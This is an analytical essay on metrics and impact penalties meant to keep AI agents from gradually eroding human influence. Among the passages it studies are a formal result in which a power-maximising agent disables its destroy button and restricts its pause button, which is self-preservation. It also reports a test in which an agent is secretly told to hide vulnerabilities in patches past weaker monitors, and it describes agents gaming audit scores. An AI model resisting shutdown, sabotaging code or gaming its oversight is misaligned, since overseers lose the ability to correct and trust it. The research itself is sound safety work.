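The calculation runs backward. In a final state, the person either has attained the goal, so C is 1, or has not, so C is 0. One step earlier, C is the average over the possible next states, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma_h$. The average takes account of how this person would act if they had that goal, how other people would act and what the agent would do. Repeating the step back to the present gives the discounted chance of attaining each goal. A second formula combines all the goals into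 one number, the person's individual power in bits:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can choose for certain among eight suppliers has 3 bits of power. If their purchasing software cuts the choice to two, they have 1 bit. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which gives more weight to reliable options. At the recommended value of 2, four goals that each have a 50% chance of success add up to 1, which gives 0 bits of power.

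Two more formulas add up people and time, with D as a measure of disempowerment:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}, \qquad D(s) = 2^{-\eta P(s)}$$

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(D(s_t) + \gamma_r D(s_{t+1}) + \gamma_r^2 D(s_{t+2}) + \dots\right)^{\rho}\right]$$

P is everyone's present power, and L is their long-term power. The parameters ξ, η and ρ set how strongly the agent should avoid inequality between people, inequality between different times, and uncertainty. A higher ξ protects the least powerful. At ξ = 1, no gain for one other person with two options can justify taking away someone's last choice between two options, but gains for two such people can if each ends up with more than four options. Ruling out the same trade for any gain to a million people would require a ξ of about 20.

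Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from stated principles. For example, they require that two certain outcomes count for more than two coin tosses, and that a single all-powerful person doesn't affect the total. Readers who reject a principle can therefore see which parts of the formulas depend on it.

### Two discount factors for human power

The factor $\gamma_h$ discounts a goal by how long a person must wait to attain it, while $\gamma_r$ discounts a person's power by how far in the future they have it. An agent could give great weight to people's power in 2050 but measure that power only by what they could achieve within a week. It could also give weight only to people's power in the near future but count goals that would take them years to attain.

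Suppose one of people's goals is to replace their government at an election four years away. With daily steps, ζ = 2 and $\gamma_h$ = 0.996, this goal counts less than 0.00001 times as much as an equally certain goal they could attain today. At $\gamma_h$ = 0.9996, it counts 0.31 times as much. Setting ζ = 2 squares the discount, which halves the effective horizon. With a low $\gamma_h$, the loss of elections would barely affect the agent's objective until shortly before one was due, however heavily the agent weighted future power.

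To see what $\gamma_r$ does, suppose a person has 100 options they could take immediately, and one of the agent's actions will leave them with a single option in five years. Let ξ, η and ρ all be 1. The inner sum in L then adds up 1 divided by the number of options, which is 0.01 before the loss and 1 after it. At $\gamma_r$ = 0.996, the time after the loss gets 0.07% of the weight. But because disempowerment is 100 times as high after the loss, the sum rises by 6.6%, about as much as if the person lost six of the 100 options today. A measure that added up options would fall by 0.07%, so this method gives late but severe losses much more weight than ordinary discounting does.

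Even so, the agent would often choose the harmful action. Heitzig and Potham want the agent to maximize power only softly, making better actions more likely but leaving worse ones possible. They hope this will limit the damage if the metric misses an important kind of power. With the softness setting and $\gamma_r$ = 0.99 from their 2025 experiment, the agent would choose the harmful action over an otherwise identical harmless one close to half the time. With the same softness setting, it would do so 42% of the time at $\gamma_r$ = 0.996 and almost never at $\gamma_r$ = 0.9996.

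The same value of 0.99 makes the agent very cautious about permanent harm that could happen soon. In one of the paper's toy problems, a person has the equivalent of 100 options, and the agent can give them a pill that causes a permanent coma. The agent does so only if the chance that the person takes the pill is below about one in a million per step.

### What the toy tests covered

The 2025 paper's only learning experiment used a small gridworld with one robot and one simulated person. A locked door kept the person from their goal, a green square, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot didn't know which square was the goal and received no reward for helping the person reach it. Every open cell counted as a possible goal, and both discount factors were 0.99. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

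This shows that an agent can learn helpful behaviour from the power metric alone. It doesn't test whether the agent would avoid a slow loss, because the only large change available was a gain in power within a few steps. It also doesn't test how the method balances the power of different people.

The 2026 paper has no learning experiment, but it proves several results about simple situations. In one, a person gives the agent commands and makes mistakes 10% of the time. At $\gamma_h$ = 0.99, the agent asks for confirmation once before it obeys, compared with twice in the 2025 version. The difference comes from whether the formula also discounts the time before the first attempt succeeds, so small changes in the definition can alter the agent's behaviour.

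A more worrying result concerns an agent that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In the paper's numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the agent's help and 90 without it, and $\gamma_r$ is 0.99. The agent disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to use it. It leaves the pause button working only if the person's chance of pressing it is below about one in eleven per step. The agent counts its own help as part of the person's power, so it treats a long pause as a loss for them.

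For the same reason, the metric can miss growing dependence. Someone who has forgotten how to manage their own affairs but has a reliable assistant can still attain many goals, so their measured power stays high. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the agent should plan as if its probability of failing at each step were higher than 1−$\gamma_r$. At $\gamma_r$ = 0.9996, the agent would assume that it will fail in less than seven years on average. Plans that leave people helpless without the agent would then score worse. Neither paper tests this change.

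The metric could also constrain an agent that has some other task, which would make it more like an impact penalty. One version permits an action only if long-term human power is expected to be at least as good as if power stayed at its present level forever. Like a baseline that restarts every week, this reference point falls as people lose influence. Heitzig and Potham also mention requiring that long-term power never fall below its initial value. That would preserve the original reference point, but they warn that the agent might have no action that satisfies the rule.

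### The missing world model

Both papers assume that the agent already has a suitable world model. The 2026 paper calls training one "difficult but out of scope" and leaves methods for large worlds to a follow-up. The model must predict what people would do under each goal they might have, which is more than an ordinary forecast requires. Its errors enter the calculation twice, because it predicts both which goals people can attain in each state and which states will occur.

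Exact backward calculation is possible only in small worlds. For larger ones, the 2025 paper proposes learning people's behaviour first and the agent's policy afterwards, but it is unsure whether the second stage will settle on a stable answer. It also gives a limit on the error from ignoring everything after H steps. As a share of the largest possible total, this limit is proportional to at least

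$$\frac{\gamma_r^H}{(1-\gamma_r)^2}$$

At $\gamma_r$ = 0.99, this factor falls below 1 after about 920 steps. At $\gamma_r$ = 0.9996 and one step a day, that takes about 107 years. The actual error could be much smaller than this limit, but the limit does not justify stopping after five years.

Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model and lead to wishful thinking. For example, a model might assume that people always understand the options an agent offers them. The agent could then satisfy the metric by offering choices that nobody can use. A better definition of power can't correct this error, because the agent would still calculate power from the same faulty predictions.

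### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Economists face a similar delay when they want to know whether a job-training programme will raise people's earnings ten years later. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed a method called the surrogate index, in which researchers use past data to estimate how short-term results predict the long-term outcome. They then run a short trial of the new programme and apply the prediction to its early results. The method is now widely used, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024).

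If Y is the long-term outcome, S the short-term results and X what researchers know about people before the trial, the surrogate index is

$$\mu(S,X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, X]$$

The estimated long-term effect is the average index among people who received the treatment, minus the average among those who didn't. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions. In the trial, treatment must be unrelated to people's prospects once X is known, which random assignment ensures. Surrogacy means that once S and X are known, knowing the treatment does not help predict Y. Comparability means that S and X predict Y the same way in the past data as in the trial.

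Suppose we want to know how new purchasing software will affect the influence of a company's staff in five years. We score influence from 0 to 100 by how far staff can change what the company buys. After six months, we measure reliance, the percentage of software recommendations that staff accept without checking. In past data, influence after five years averages 80 minus 0.4 times reliance after six months. We give the new software to 100 of 200 companies at random. After six months, reliance is 50% in those companies and 20% in the others, so their predicted influence scores after five years are 60 and 72, and the estimated loss is 12 points. An impact penalty could use this estimate after six months, without five years of data on the new software.

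### How the index fails

The estimate is too low if the software reduces influence in a way that reliance doesn't capture. For example, companies might stop training junior buyers because the software does the simple work. Six months later, the experienced staff still check the recommendations, but in five years many of them will have left and nobody will be able to replace them. If this reduces influence by another 18 points, the real loss is 30 points, and a penalty based on the index is 60% too low. Adding more short-term measures, such as the number of trainees, makes surrogacy more plausible, but only if the past data includes companies that stopped training people.

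Using data from before such AI existed causes a different error. Older software often made mistakes, so even staff who relied on it regularly practiced correcting it. If the new software is right much more often, the same reliance could erode more of their skill. Suppose each point of reliance now reduces influence by 1 point instead of 0.4. The real loss is again 30 points, even though the index includes the right short-term measure. Nobody could have learned the new relationship from the old data. Any five-year result available in 2026 must use reliance measured by 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

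The index can also overestimate the loss. Perhaps companies that relied heavily on software in the past were already cutting staff, so influence would have fallen anyway. If each point of reliance caused a loss of only 0.1 points, the real loss would be 3 points instead of 12. Because the errors can go in either direction, a designer can't correct for them by doubling the penalty.

In the worst case, the index predicts a gain when the actual long-run effect is a loss. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* illustrates this surrogate paradox with a change that raises short-term engagement but reduces the number of people who stay in the long run. In our example, staff might check unfamiliar software more carefully for the first six months, lowering reliance from 20% to 15%. The index would then predict a 2-point gain in influence,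 even if everyone stopped checking in the second year.

A trial of separate companies also misses effects that spread between them. If universities close their purchasing courses because the software is popular, both groups of companies lose future staff. The difference between the groups doesn't include this loss, however long the trial lasts. Kulveit and colleagues consider such spillovers central to the gradual loss of influence.

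### Tests on customers and continuing exposure

The surrogate index has worked well where companies could later check its estimates against the actual outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used it to estimate the effect of a marketing decision on customer revenue over 18 months. After the first month, its estimates were statistically indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Choosing whom to target by revenue from the first one to six months alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice, so it mattered to learn how early outcomes related to long-term revenue.

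*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examines 200 experiments at Netflix and concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the gain from running more and shorter experiments outweighs the lower reliability of each one. This tradeoff makes sense for a company that can reverse a bad change to its website, but less sense for a decision that could permanently reduce people's influence, because many correct estimates would not make up for one serious mistake.

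Companies also often use cruder methods. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes one called the "autosurrogate", the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. For influence, that would mean assuming that the loss after six months predicts the loss after five years. No single conversion factor would fit the earlier three-sector example, because losses that look almost the same at first later diverge.

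Most exposure to AI also continues after a trial ends. A company that tests purchasing software for six months may use it for years. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) handles this by using the short-term results in each period to predict those in the next, and the results in the last period to predict the final outcome. Over five years, a six-month trial covers the first of ten periods and leaves nine to predict. If each prediction overstates by 5% how much of the effect carries over, the final estimate is 55% too high. This is still a rollout, but with steps of six months instead of one day.

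The index also becomes a less reliable measure of human influence the more an agent optimizes against it. An agent penalized for high reliance could ask staff to click a box to confirm that they checked each recommendation. Measured reliance would fall, but the staff's influence might not rise. In past data, low reliance could reliably predict high influence because no agent was trying to lower the measured number.

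### Which data exists for influence

The methods need different data, and some of it would be much easier to collect than the rest.

| Method | Data it needs | Availability for human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step model | Records of action sequences as long as the horizon, with the results | Almost none for AI agents over five years |
| Discounted-future model | Many short transitions, including the late stages of a loss | Companies could collect early stages now; late stages under advanced AI haven't happened |
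| Human power metric | A world model, a set of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them | Works in toy worlds; no adequate model of a society |
| Surrogate index | A short trial, plus past data that links early results to later influence | Trials are feasible; five-year results come from before current AI |

The surrogate index is the most practical method for a single company or profession, because it doesn't require a model of how the whole system works and researchers can collect some of the missing data over time. A study that began measuring reliance in 2026 would have five-year results in 2031. By then, companies would probably use different AI, so researchers would have to check whether the relationship between early reliance and later results still held. Results after one or two years would give an earlier indication, but they wouldn't show a loss that begins in the fourth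 year.

A discounted-future model could use data from many places sooner, since no single record has to cover five years. For a society-wide loss, though, it would have to extrapolate to stages that nobody has observed. The power metric could give the other methods a better outcome to predict than reliance or income, but it doesn't supply any of this data.

A designer could also combine them in an impact penalty by simulating the first six months after a decision and using a surrogate index for the following years, much as model-based agents use a value function after a short rollout. Errors would then have fewer simulated steps in which to build up, but the penalty would still depend on past data to link the first six months to the fifth year.

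## Measuring accumulated influence instead of predicting it

A company that uses purchasing software can measure its staff's influence now and every few months afterward, instead of predicting what it will be in five years. If the total loss grows too large, the company can make the software more cautious. This avoids the compounding errors of a long prediction. But the company learns about a loss only after it has happened, so the method works only if the measurements reveal a decline early enough for people to recover.

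### A running account

Before the software starts work, the company records a starting level of human influence over purchasing. For example, buyers could object to a random sample of orders, and an auditor could count how often the objections change what the company buys. The company could also switch the software off for a day to see whether staff can still do the purchasing, which would reveal a loss of skill that the first test would not detect. Suppose the combined score from the two tests is 80 out of 100.

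Every quarter, the auditor repeats the tests in the same way and subtracts the new score from the starting score of 80. If the scores are 79.5, 79 and 78.5, the total drop is 0.5, then 1, then 1.5 points. Comparing each score only with the previous quarter's would show a drop of 0.5 every time.

The company then compares the total with an allowance, such as one point a year. If the total exceeds the allowance, the company raises λ, the weight of the impact penalty, for everything the software does in the next quarter. If the total is below the allowance, the company can lower λ. The higher penalty applies only to future actions, since the software can no longer avoid past ones.

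In the earlier correspondence example, the agent would take the extra step of asking the person first only if λ was above 4. Nobody has to know that number in advance, because λ keeps rising as long as the person is losing influence too fast.

This works only if the penalty detects the actions that cause the loss. If it misses a harm that comes after the episode, raising λ makes no difference.

The measurements also have to stay comparable over time. Sharma and colleagues analysed a year of rated Claude conversations, an early series of this kind, but its values can rise or fall just because users rate different conversations.

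### Adjusting λ from observed outcomes

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give an exact rule for changing λ. In their method, an agent proposes several actions and a group of weaker AI models scores each one. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a safe default action, much as in attainable utility preservation (AUP). After each action, someone observes a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and λ changes to

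$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the rate of bad outcomes the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One bad outcome therefore cancels 19 harmless ones, and λ stays level only if one outcome in 20 is bad. λ is itself a running account with a fixed starting point, because at any time it equals its starting value plus η times the difference between the total loss so far and the total allowed so far.

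The rule comes with a guarantee. Let $\bar{\lambda}$ be a level at which the penalty outweighs any advantage of departing from the default. Above it, the agent always takes the default action and does no harm, so λ falls again. It can therefore never exceed $\bar{\lambda}$ by more than η, which limits the average loss over the first T rounds:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \ell_t \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar{\lambda} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

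If $\bar{\lambda}$ is 3 and λ starts at 0, the last term is 11/T. With a target of 5%, the limit is 8.7% after 300 rounds and 5.1% after 10,000. The limit holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, with a harmless default action in each situation and some penalty on every other action. It also assumes that someone observes the exact loss right after each action. It is doubtful that a harmless default exists when the loss is a fall in human influence. If staff lose influence because the company is cutting jobs, the measured loss continues even when the software does nothing. λ then keeps rising, and the software stays idle without protecting anyone.

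A limit on the rate of harm also allows the total to grow forever. Setting α to 0 would prevent this, because λ would never fall. The same guarantee would then limit the total, in this example to 11 bad outcomes. A limit on the total is closer to what a designer needs for losses that people can't reverse. But every false alarm would raise λ permanently, so with a noisy measure the agent would eventually do nothing except the default.

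Overman and Bayati tested the rule on 300 real software issues. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, each with a different amount of effort. With probability one half, the researchers secretly told the agent to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten reviewers, all running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four random files from the project. The default was the lowest-effort patch.

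| Setting | Vulnerable patch chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rule came close to its targets, but the agent solved far fewer issues under it. Without a penalty, the agent solved 17 percentage points more issues than the default did. With a target of 5%, that lead fell to 2.3 points.

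The rule also kept the rate of vulnerable patches close to its target when conditions changed suddenly. In one test, the share of issues with a planted vulnerability jumped from 20% to 80%. The target was 5%, and the agent submitted vulnerable patches for 6.1% of issues during that phase, compared with 18.2% under a voting scheme that adjusted its own threshold.

A gridworld test compares the rule with AUP at a fixed λ. An agent crosses a grid that fills with wildlife in summer and empties in winter. At λ = 0.2, the AUP agent did more harm than the adaptive agent in a summer sample. In a winter sample, the AUP agent did less harm but stood still for up to 33 steps in a row. Overall, the two agents did harm at nearly equal rates, but the adaptive agent earned a reward of 70 and the AUP agent 62. A fixed λ could likewise become unsuitable when a company replaces its AI system with a more capable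 one.

### When the harm shows years later

In these tests, someone knew at once whether an action was harmful. Overman and Bayati knew which patches contained vulnerabilities because they had ordered them. They also prove a version of the guarantee for delayed labels. If every loss becomes known within D rounds, the last term of the limit becomes

$$\frac{(\bar{\lambda} - \lambda_0)/\eta + D + 1}{T}$$

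A delay of a few rounds hardly matters. But if an agent makes one decision a day and any harm shows only after five years (1,825 rounds), the last term rises from 11/T to 1,836/T and takes about 100 years to fall to 5 percentage points.

During the first five years, no labels arrive and λ stays at 0, so the agent could make a harmful decision every day. Once they start arriving, λ passes 3 within 11 days and the agent switches to the default. But labels for the earlier decisions keep arriving for another five years and push λ above 520. At 0.015 a day, λ then takes 95 years to fall back to 3. The agent would do harm every day for five years, then take only the default action for about a century, and its average over the whole period would meet the 5% target.

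Treating a missing label as a sign of no harm would be worse. Each decision without a label would lower λ by 0.015, so a penalty that started at λ = 3 would disappear after 200 days.

A designer could use early signs as provisional labels, as with the surrogate index, but these would contain errors. Overman and Bayati show that random errors average out over time, while consistent errors can shift the long-run rate by as much as their own size. If labels understate the loss by 0.05 each time, the true rate could settle at 10% when the target is 5%. Labels that overlook a slow loss of skill would be wrong in the same direction every time. Overman and Bayati also consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, and a permanent loss of influence might happen only once.

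### How long a decline takes to notice

Even prompt measurements of influence would be noisy, because they depend on which orders the auditor samples and how staff respond that day. Suppose each quarterly score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, while true influence falls by 2 points a year. The fall in one quarter is then 0.5 points, a tenth of that standard deviation.

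The company can fit a straight line through all its scores and test whether it slopes downward. With n measurements, a time Δ apart, and noise σ, the standard error of the slope is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\Delta\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the decline when the true slope is about 2.8 times this standard error. Reaching that ratio takes 22 quarterly measurements, spanning about 5.3 years. By then, staff have lost about 10.5 points.

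| Measurements | Noise (points) | True decline per year | Time to detect | Points lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 5 | 2 | 8 years | 16 |
| Quarterly | 5 | 2 | 5.3 years | 10.5 |
| Monthly | 5 | 2 | 3.6 years | 7.2 |
| Weekly | 5 | 2 | 2.2 years | 4.5 |
| Quarterly | 2.5 | 2 | 3.3 years | 6.5 |
| Monthly | 2.5 | 2 | 2.3 years | 4.5 |
| Quarterly | 5 | 1 | 8.3 years | 8.3 |
| Quarterly | 5 | 4 | 3.3 years | 13 |

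To halve the delay, the company would have to measure about eight times as often. Halving the noise helps about as much as measuring four times as often. The test detects a faster decline sooner, but people have lost more influence by then.

Frequent measurement helps much less if successive errors are related. If a reorganization makes staff gloomy for six months, 26 weekly surveys will all contain much the same error.

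Measuring the starting level well also helps. If the company knew that level exactly, it would need only 13 quarters, or about 3.3 years. It could get close to this by taking many measurements before the software arrives, but not by taking them afterwards.

Testing for a decline every quarter also raises the overall chance of a false alarm, because each test can produce one. A stricter threshold of 0.1% would reduce false alarms but lengthen the delay to about 6.8 years.

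The company can raise λ before a test is conclusive, but if it acts on single scores, it will often adjust λ in the wrong direction. After one year, staff have lost 2 points and the allowance is 1. Even if the company knew their starting level exactly, the measured loss would be below the allowance about 42% of the time, and the company would lower λ instead of raising it.

The delay matters most if losses are hard to reverse. In the three-sector example with feedback and no correction, an existing loss grows by 10% a year by itself. If every agent stopped causing new losses once people had lost 10.5 points in each sector, the loss would still grow to about 27 points over the next ten years. If people also won back 20% of the loss each year, it would shrink to less than 4 points. A company that wants to keep the total below a fixed limit therefore has to act well before the total reaches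 it. If people could not recover from a loss of more than 10 points, the quarterly test would usually detect the decline too late.

### Environmental review as a precedent

Environmental regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) describes how Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970. Nobody planned this loss, which came from hundreds of separate decisions to convert small tracts. In the Florida Everglades, the damage came from canals, roads and wells added one at a time, and Odum saw no clear way to reverse it.

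Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before going ahead. An agency that studies each project separately could approve a hundred small ones without considering their combined effect. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, therefore told agencies to add each project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever was responsible for them. The rule covered actions that are "individually minor but collectively significant".

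In 2020 the council deleted the definition and told agencies generally to leave out effects that were "remote in time" or came from "a lengthy causal chain", which would exclude most of the processes that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The council's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions* (2022) restored cumulative effects, partly to clarify what agencies had to study. In February 2025, after a presidential order, the council moved to withdraw all of its regulations under the act. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final in January.

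The act itself still requires agencies to study reasonably foreseeable effects. But in May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that they need not analyse the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. Scarlett (2025), who chairs the council, says in non-binding guidance, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, that agencies may still analyse those effects if it would help them decide.

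Cumulative assessment had often been poor even while the rule was in force. *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements*, a review of 33 US statements, found that documentation had improved since 1990 but was still inconsistent. *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States* (Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the historical problems persist. *Trends, issues and insights in cumulative effects assessment* (Blakley), a review of the international literature, found that the concept was still not well understood in 2018. These findings concern the quality of the assessments, so they don't show how much damage the rules prevented.

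Cumulative effects assessment in Canada also had not delivered the environmental protection it promised, according to Duinker and Greig in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*. Companies usually carried out the assessments themselves when they applied for approval of a project. Dubé writes in *Assessing Cumulative Effects of Canadian Waters* that these assessments failed to track and predict accumulating change relative to limits. A company that wants a permit has little reason to look for damage from other companies' projects, and may not have the data to find it.

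An AI developer that kept this record for its own agents would be in a similar position. Blakley reports strong calls for assessments of whole regions. Similarly, an independent auditor might measure human influence across a whole company or profession, whichever AI systems it uses.

US environmental review also lacks the last step of the loop. The law requires agencies to consider environmental effects but not to choose the less harmful option, so an agency can report serious cumulative damage and still approve the next project. If an AI agent's λ rises automatically with the measured total, the damage directly affects what the agent does next.

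### Which agent to penalize

Suppose a company uses ten AI agents, and its staff lose 8 points of influence in two years. The total doesn't show whether one agent caused the whole loss, all ten contributed, or a reorganization unrelated to AI caused it.

Even complete records would not always settle how much of a loss to attribute to each agent. Suppose two agents each persuade the company to drop one of its two human reviewers, which together ends human review. If either agent had not acted, the company would still have a reviewer, so we could hold each agent responsible for the whole loss, but the two penalties would then add up to twice the loss. If we instead penalize each agent only for the additional loss it causes when it acts, the first may receive almost no penalty. Splitting the penalty equally gives the right total, but the split is a convention and doesn't identify a single true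 cause.

If the company raises λ for all ten agents, it doesn't have to work out how much of the past loss each one caused. The measured total determines λ, and each agent's penalty then depends on its own deviation from the baseline. An agent that rarely takes decisions away from staff would be almost unaffected. But if the deviation measure misses the harmful actions, a higher λ could push agents towards them, because they carry no penalty. So if human influence keeps falling while λ rises, the company should suspect that the penalty measures the wrong thing or that the cause lies outside the agents.

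To estimate one agent's effect, the company could use it in only some departments, chosen at random. If departments' scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points and the agent reduces influence by 1 point, the company would need about 390 departments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Few companies have that many departments, so an AI developer or a regulator would have to combine data from many companies.

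Agents could also learn to improve the score without giving staff more influence. Only an agent that plans beyond the current quarter gains from a lower λ in the next one. Such an agent might, for example, give in to objections on the orders it expects the auditor to sample. The auditor should therefore choose the sample after the agent has acted and keep the results where the agent can't change them.

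Some losses are too widespread for any one company to prevent. One company could raise λ until its own software did nothing, but universities would still close their purchasing courses if thousands of other companies used similar software. To prevent this, companies would need a shared measurement and an agreement to tighten their penalties together.
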